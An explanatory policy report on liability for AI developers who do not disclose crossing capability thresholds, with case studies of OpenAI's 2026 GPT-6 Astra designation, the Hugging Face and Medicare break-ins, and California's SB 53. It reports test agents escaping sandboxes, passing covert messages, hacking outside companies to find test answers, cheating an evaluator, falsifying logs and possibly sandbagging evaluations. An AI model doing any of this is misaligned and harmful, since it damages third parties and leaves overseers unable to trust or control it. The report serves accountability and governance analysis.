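# Liability and personal accountability for AI developers who do not disclose crossing a declared capability threshold

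## What it means to cross a capability threshold and to disclose it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that says which abilities the company looks for, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company has promised to add safeguards, withhold the model or stop developing it, and sometimes to tell other people.

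Non-disclosure is the failure to tell those who ought to know, in time and truthfully, that a model has crossed a threshold or may have. In the early years of these frameworks, non-disclosure was little more than a broken promise. California and the European Union have since given the frameworks some legal force, and legislators are now considering whether to hold executives personally accountable for non-disclosure, as officers in several older industries already are.

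METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, first proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. By METR's count, only nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and only eight contain conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no thresholds, so a duty to disclose a crossing would not apply to those companies unless the law itself set the threshold.

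### How companies write a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

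In cybersecurity, OpenAI classes a model as High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks at scale, for instance by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. The 2025 text also commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what a Critical standard of safeguards would be.

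Anthropic defines its thresholds similarly. In the version that METR reproduces, a model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic now uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-2 covering only novel ones.

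Almost every key term in these definitions, such as "significantly", "substantially", "many" and "reasonably hardened", is a matter of degree. One forum critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the High level for cybersecurity "sounds pretty vague" and that a model might help human attackers enormously before it automated anything. Some companies do rely on numerical thresholds, xAI and Magic most of all according to METR, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires risk tiers to be measurable. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that the science of evaluation is immature and needs the flexibility. That seems right scientifically, but it makes enforcement harder, because a prosecutor or regulator would have to prove that a model had crossed a threshold the company defined in imprecise terms.

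### From a test score to a public notice

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that signals the model may have reached the capability level. Staff compile the scores, with notes on how far to trust them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert attacks, outside testers or laboratory studies. A separate Safeguards Report covers OpenAI's planned protections and the remaining risk.

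The panel, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. A board committee can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies from a campaigning nonprofit, urges OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the panel. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, but says only that the panel "may" review determinations.

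The last step is notifying outsiders, and developers promise little about it. OpenAI commits to publishing results for "major deployments", redacted or summarized where it thinks necessary. Its framework sets no deadline for telling anyone that a model has crossed a threshold, and does not commit the company to telling a government. The Future of Life Institute asks for a commitment to notify authorities.

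In May 2026 OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the new Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). Its procedure for reporting to authorities covers critical safety incidents, the harmful or dangerous events that a developer must report by law. Under the framework, OpenAI publishes details of a model's assessment at launch. A model can cross a threshold without any incident, because it can be capable of serious harm while sitting unused on a company's servers.

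### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI told the public more about GPT-6 Astra, and earlier, than its framework required. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in the unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. It was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it planned tests with government agencies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company described its assessment as preliminary and had not yet classified the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary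 evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold.

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), twenty-five days after the first notice. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company planned to restrict the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Rollout began on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gave the Critical level in its second sentence. The public therefore knew of the possible crossing almost four weeks before it could use the model. However, every date in this sequence comes from OpenAI, including the date on which its staff first reached the conclusion.

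OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that a rewrite was under way. The designation still used the 2025 test almost word for word, so OpenAI did not change the threshold as Astra approached it.

The public statements do not give an outsider enough information to judge whether OpenAI kept the promise attached to the threshold. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until Critical safeguards have been specified in writing. OpenAI reports that it paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident (a July break-in by its own agents at another company), continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August, before the designation. One could argue that OpenAI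 was writing the Critical standard as it went, and that the halt had no legal force while the company only suspected a crossing. One could also argue that the commitment to halt should be read literally, so that continuing any development broke it.

### Why a crossing is a matter of judgement

The evidence for Astra's designation was strong but left room for argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, on a build that turned out to lack some of the official release's security measures. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

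In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A browser and an operating system may or may not count as "many hardened real-world critical systems." OpenAI decided that the evidence as a whole was enough. A company that wanted to protect a launch could have quoted Irregular and reached the opposite conclusion, and it would have been difficult to prove that it had lied.

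The biology results depended partly on how refusals were scored. In one multiple-choice test on laboratory know-how, OpenAI set the cut-off at 80%, the consensus score of experts. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous ones. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. That adjustment raised the number of cut-offs for High that Astra passed from two to three, out of four. OpenAI also suspects that two of the four tests have become too easy to be informative. It treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and wrote that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

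The cut-offs for Critical in biology have even weaker support. OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the four tests, and it admits that setting the number was difficult.

A low score on a capability test proves less than a high one. OpenAI regards any test result as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs may reveal more capability. Astra could also deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

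All this makes it hard to say when a model crossed the threshold. Some version of Astra presumably had the ability before anyone measured it. OpenAI could not rule out the ability on 6 August and said on 1 September that the model had it. The company reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that, as a precaution, it has treated models as over a threshold whenever it could not rule out a crossing. It had done so in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model behind the first dispute under California's new law.

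A legal duty that began at "cannot rule out" would give the earliest warning, but companies might attach the phrase to every new model, and readers would stop noticing it. A duty that began at formal designation would be easier to prove, but the company would choose when the duty began. The earlier trigger looks better for a confidential notice to a government, where a false alarm does little harm, but the case for it is less clear for a public statement subject to penalties.

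### Five ways disclosure can fail

The clearest failure is concealment, where tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, decision-makers receive the report, and the company says nothing or denies it. This is also the easiest failure to prove, because it leaves documents and witnesses. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, so there could be many potential witnesses.

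A company can also disclose a crossing truthfully but late. OpenAI ties publication to major deployments, so it could use a Critical model internally for months without breaking its promise to publish. One can prove delay only if a rule specifies which event starts the disclosure period and how many days it lasts.

Or the company may never run the test. OpenAI's framework applies to a deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a new threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, so OpenAI has room to decide that a model needs no testing. This may be the most troublesome of the five failures for a legislator, because a company that does not test has no result to hide, and a law that punishes only knowing silence gives it a reason not to test.

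The worrying case is a company that redefines a threshold after learning that its model has crossed it. OpenAI's changes to the framework in April 2025 are a partial precedent. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a category and abolished the "low" and "medium" levels, presenting the new levels as a streamlining. It also allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that it acknowledged the adjustment publicly, stayed more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk, and that experts were divided over the changes. OpenAI published all of this with a log of changes, and nothing in it suggests that the company was hiding a known crossing.

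Finally, a company can mislead readers about a result using only true numbers. If OpenAI had published Astra's 63.33% beside the 80% cut-off and left out the refusals, readers would have concluded that the model fell well short. If it had quoted Irregular on fully hardened targets and left out the browser attack, the model would have looked safer than OpenAI's own experts believed it was. OpenAI published the refusals along with the score, and the browser attack along with the quote.

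### Legal terms

Civil liability means that a court or regulator can make a wrongdoer pay compensation or a penalty, or order it to act or to stop. Criminal liability means that the state can prosecute an offence, and a conviction can bring a fine or, for a human being, prison. A state-of-mind requirement specifies what the accused must have known or intended, and ranges from nothing (strict liability) through carelessness and knowledge to wilful intent. A company is a legal person separate from the people who run it, so a fine on the company does not by itself penalise an executive, and personal liability has to attach to a named individual. Indemnification is a company's promise to pay an officer's legal costs, settlements or fines, often backed by insurance, and where the law allows it, the company can end up paying a penalty imposed on the officer.

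State of mind matters most for the failures just described. Concealment and misleading description usually involve someone who knew the result. If the model was never tested, nobody had a result to know, so only a rule based on carelessness or strict liability would apply. An executive who has read that the developer "cannot rule out" a crossing and stays silent falls between these cases. Whether knowing of that doubt counts as knowing of a crossing depends on how the legislature words the offence.

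OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes two companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, but does not name any individual as accountable. The Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. That person would be a natural choice to bear a personal duty, but the document sets no penalty.

Existing civil law may cover some of this without a new statute. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in American negligence cases, because courts ask what was reasonable and do not simply accept what was common. Its example is a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was at fault for sailing without a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a claimant might use a developer's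 own framework as evidence of what reasonable care required. The argument is plausible, but a negligence claim ordinarily needs someone who has suffered harm. If a company hides a crossing and nobody gets hurt, usually no one can bring a claim, and punishment for not disclosing it has to come from a statute, a regulator's order or a contract.

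## The warnings of 2026 and what followed from them

Someone harmed by an AI company may have good reasons not to sue. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI models that use tools to work through long tasks without a human directing each step. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. Hugging Face responded by partnering with OpenAI to repair the damage. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) calls this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry.

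The break-in was an incident rather than a threshold crossing, and OpenAI disclosed it the day after linking it to its own agents. Even so, it is the best-documented case so far of how news of a dangerous ability spreads within a frontier developer and reaches people outside it. People inside OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks beforehand, and in the months afterwards the industry's leaders issued a series of public warnings and promises.

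### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI published its own account in a technical report on 26 August. By 26 May, agents in its research environment had found a way onto the internet from runs that should have had no access, and had begun leaving messages for one another on an internal server. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that an intruder had administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7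 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or grasp its significance.

The agents were back on the internet a day later. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for answers to the tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

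Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a new alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents had gained access to 956 stored secrets. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in it had suffered. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker by trying to warn Hugging Face. That was on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

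OpenAI took nearly eight weeks after the first sighting to understand what it had seen. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But nobody in this account hid a break-in they knew about. The team that saw the traffic in May missed its importance, the staff on call in June thought the test could safely continue, and the leaders in July did not know what the June responders had found. A penalty for knowingly staying silent would not have applied to any of them, but a duty to look for such signs and report them to superiors might have.

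The incident also exposes a gap in OpenAI's promises about thresholds. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the promise to publish results did not cover it, and outsiders learned what it could do only because it attacked someone. OpenAI's report concludes that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, yet OpenAI placed no model at Critical until Astra. There may be a good explanation for this, since one company's servers are not "many" critical systems and the agents worked as a group.

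### What the states did

On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General and fourteen other attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and suggested that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run one responsibly, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. They also told it to preserve eleven categories of material, including everything about its "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion. They specified only one sanction, for failing to preserve that material, and it would apply only if the matter reached court.

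Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. Two days later, OpenAI published its report. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group that studies AI risk, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The May sighting and the June alert fall outside that week. The public therefore still relies mostly on OpenAI's account and anonymous sources in the press for what staff knew and when.

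California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its law against unfair business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing and then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. California says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

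California has not yet proved its allegations, but its suit shows that a state can pursue an AI company for misleading the public without waiting for a new AI law. The penalties may be small. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation, so eighty incidents counted as one violation each would total $200,000. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

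### The Medicare portal

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell an Australian government agency.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Guardian Australia. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare,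 on 10 September.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email reported a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had used it to read internal files and create a small test file on the server, but that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Nothing in the email appears to be false, but a busy official could easily have taken it for a routine bug report and missed that OpenAI's own agent had broken in.

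Staff at the agency first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, so the government caused part of the delay. A legal duty to notify would have to specify both a deadline and a recipient who could act on the notice.

White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October. He admitted that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. OpenAI may not be held to account any further. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current Australian law and that nobody expected OpenAI to face consequences. The federal police had not opened an investigation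 because they had received no formal report of a crime.

OpenAI may have been so much slower this time because no one in Canberra knew that anything had happened, whereas Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and was looking for the culprit. A more innocent explanation is that the Medicare case emerged from an enormous review, probably along with others that staff had to sort through. It is unclear from the published record which explanation is correct. In either case, OpenAI was free to set its own deadline. It would be at least as free to decide when to disclose that it had crossed a capability threshold, because a crossing has no victim who might notice.

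### Whether any law required a report

On 24 July the legal website Lawfare published *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* by Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at LawAI, a legal research organisation. They concluded that state law arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

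Arnold and Llerena found every element open to doubt. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might simply have used every means available to finish the task. ExploitGym tested hacking ability, but OpenAI had not designed it to draw out an attack on a real company. The risk element looked hardest to satisfy, because the break-in injured no one and cost little compared with the disasters the laws are meant to address. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated more flatly that California's law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better, because the exclusion applies only to tests designed to provoke the deception itself.

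Their doubt about deception has weakened since July. In September, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reported that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls AI companies (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The agents had also falsified logs of their own activity. A prosecutor would still have to show an increase in catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that a contained break-in did not show one.

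European law might not have covered the incident either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the incident could plausibly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident only as serious harm to property, and "property" there appears to mean physical objects.

Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that a company must answer difficult questions about deception and catastrophic risk before it knows whether it has to report, even though reports are meant to help answer those questions. They would require companies to report surprising events, security failures, and signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, whether or not anyone was harmed. A duty to report signs of advanced ability would be close to a duty to report crossing a capability threshold. They also want governments to see more of what companies do with unreleased models, since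 existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

### Warnings and promises without a penalty

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that the companies were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

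Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such evaluators could ask questions, warn and publish, but could not stop anything. They compare these evaluators with bank supervisors, who are not paid by the bank and can escalate from a question to an order.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that signed the accord and then hid that it had crossed a threshold would be breaking its promise, though a state might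 still sue over any misleading public statements.

Companies can also withdraw a promise before it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from its safety framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute, whose index KQED cited in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

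Anthropic did this openly, and its reasoning is consistent with Amodei's essay. If one company stops while its rivals carry on, it falls behind and the world may be no safer. But if competition can override a pledge, it will tend to do so when the pledge matters most, because a company close to a dangerous threshold probably has rivals close to it too.

### Why warnings may not be enough

The argument starts from private information. A developer runs the tests, keeps the logs and decides what to publish, so outsiders mostly learn what it chooses to tell them. Sometimes the developer does not know what happened either. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. When KQED wrote about the incident in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed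 that models had escaped containment. Meta followed in August. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other developers had no incidents, did not look, or found incidents and did not disclose them.

Competition gives companies a reason not to disclose dangerous abilities. A company that announces one may have to delay a release and face investigators while its rivals keep selling. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point to the money involved, citing an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. OpenAI nevertheless gave early notice about Astra despite these pressures.

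Mackenzie Arnold, who co-wrote the Lawfare analysis, said in a statement that LawAI published, "Voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient." He called for mandatory reporting.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability from accountability. Answerability is the obligation to explain and justify what one did. Accountability also requires that a bad explanation can have consequences, such as a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction. They want developers to record who made each important decision, but warn that if such a record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". Kwon's appearance in Canberra is a good example of answerability. A named executive explained himself in public and admitted that OpenAI had been too slow, but no official had the power to do much about it.

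The authors do not claim that penalties would have prevented any of this. They reason largely by analogy with older institutions, and acknowledge that their theories do not establish that their proposals would work. They first ask only that companies publish who can stop a project and who answers for letting it proceed. Publishing this would be useful even without a penalty, because a regulator cannot hold someone to account for a decision until it knows who made it.

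### The case against punishing silence

Companies disclosed a lot in 2026 without any threat of punishment. OpenAI named itself as the attacker within a day of suspecting its own involvement, presented its findings at a security conference and published a report that included embarrassing details about its staff. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models. *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech article in Computertrends, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report such intrusions.

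OpenAI's candour also brought it trouble. Within four months of its first announcement, it had received the attorneys general's letter, a subpoena and a lawsuit from its home state. Arnold and Llerena, who favour mandatory reporting, predicted in July that companies which volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A lawyer at a rival company might reasonably advise it to disclose less.

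Penalties could add to the incentive not to test. A developer can also avoid searching old logs or putting doubts in writing. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger where a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, and would have the law set minimum requirements for the assessments. Executives who faced prison might be especially careful to limit what their staff tell them.

This is a serious objection to a badly designed penalty, but a weaker argument for the voluntary system. OpenAI made its fullest disclosures after Hugging Face had gone public, when silence would have been risky, but it waited for weeks in the Medicare case, where silence was safe. Voluntary disclosure is also part of the reason scrutiny falls mainly on companies that speak up, because a company that says nothing has broken no rule. If every developer had to report, the candid ones would at least stand out less.

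### Leniency for prompt reports

A law could punish companies that stay silent and be lenient with those that report promptly. American aviation has done something like this since the 1970s. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports and returns a dated slip to the sender as proof of submission.

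The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have the power to punish, sets out the benefit in its Advisory Circular 00-46. If it later finds that the person broke a rule, it records the violation but does not impose a fine or suspend a licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
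- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026, so under the ten-day rule its protection would have run out by 22 August, almost three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. In the Hugging Face case, the result depends on when OpenAI "should have" known. If the count starts on 20 July, OpenAI reported in time. If it starts with the alert of 27 June, the deadline for reporting the compromised server was 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations and four days before its agents got into Hugging Face. A report by then might not have prevented the break-in, but its recipient would have had a chance to ask why the evaluations were resuming.

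Several features of the aviation system would not carry over easily to AI. Confidentiality works partly because there are so many pilots, whereas anyone in the field could probably tell which of the handful of frontier developers had sent an anonymous report. The FAA can promise leniency only for its own penalties. A developer also has to worry about fifteen attorneys general, private lawsuits and investors, so a federal promise would protect it much less unless Congress made the promise bind the others too. The system also excludes accidents and crimes, the cases in which a company has most to lose by reporting.

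Aviation's leniency would also mean little without penalties. Pilots value the protection because the FAA can otherwise suspend their licences. An AI company that faces no punishment for silence gains nothing from immunity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical case studies, treats enforcement as a basic feature of a reporting system. It also discusses what changes when the agency receiving reports is not a regulator.

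Leniency might suit the crossing of a capability threshold better than it suits an incident, because a company that builds a very capable model has not necessarily done anything wrong. The law could exempt prompt, truthful notice from any penalty and punish only delay, concealment or a failure to test. But it could not remove the commercial cost of reporting. A developer that reports a crossing may have to hold back its most valuable product, whereas a pilot who reports a near miss can usually fly again the next day.

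In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including mandatory reporting by a fixed deadline and a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, though the government had not said what the deadline would be.

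## California's SB 53 and the first dispute over a declared threshold

California's frontier AI law was in force months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the act as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can now enforce promises that used to be voluntary.

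Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI had announced at launch that the model might have crossed a threshold. The dispute was about what the company then had to do, and nobody accused it of hiding the possible crossing.

### The High classification

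On launch day, Sam Altman posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule out that possibility.

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It measured these skills with hacking-competition puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks for the model to break into. OpenAI would consider a model High only if it passed the cut-off on all three tests, though passing would not prove that it was High. GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough. Its successor,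 GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 80% of the network scenarios, up from 53%, and passed all three cut-offs.

OpenAI had grounds for not classifying GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Its simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and the model still failed the scenario that required evading security software. The model also solved none of the harder multi-stage attacks set by Irregular, the outside security firm that later tested Astra. OpenAI published these results together with the High classification.

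### The disputed wording

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had declared the threshold crossed and then skipped one of the safeguards it had promised. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The missing safeguard concerned misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its monitors or sabotaging research. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI, among other things, to have safeguards against misalignment in place for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model by OpenAI's own staff and systems.

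OpenAI replied that this item applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify the condition in future versions.

The dispute is over how to read an OpenAI table that lists the risk at each threshold in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI describes a model that evades its sandboxes and monitors. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI applies the autonomy condition to the safeguard as well, because it thinks the safeguard exists to deal with that particular risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel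 of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

Other parts of the framework partly support each side. In a separate table, OpenAI requires a safeguards report on misalignment when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any tracked area. This favours OpenAI, because the entry would be partly redundant if every model with High cyber ability already needed the safeguards. But OpenAI also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it might make to show it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. There, low autonomy is a claim for the company to demonstrate in its report, and does not excuse it from writing one. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its internal monitoring, which checked the model's activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for such a report.

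The critics' reading seems to fit the text better, although OpenAI's may well be what the drafters meant. The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI's defence also depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. Its framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a High-level cyberattack, without human direction and tricking people where necessary. This is a demanding standard. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust test or cut-off for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes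 such as TerminalBench.

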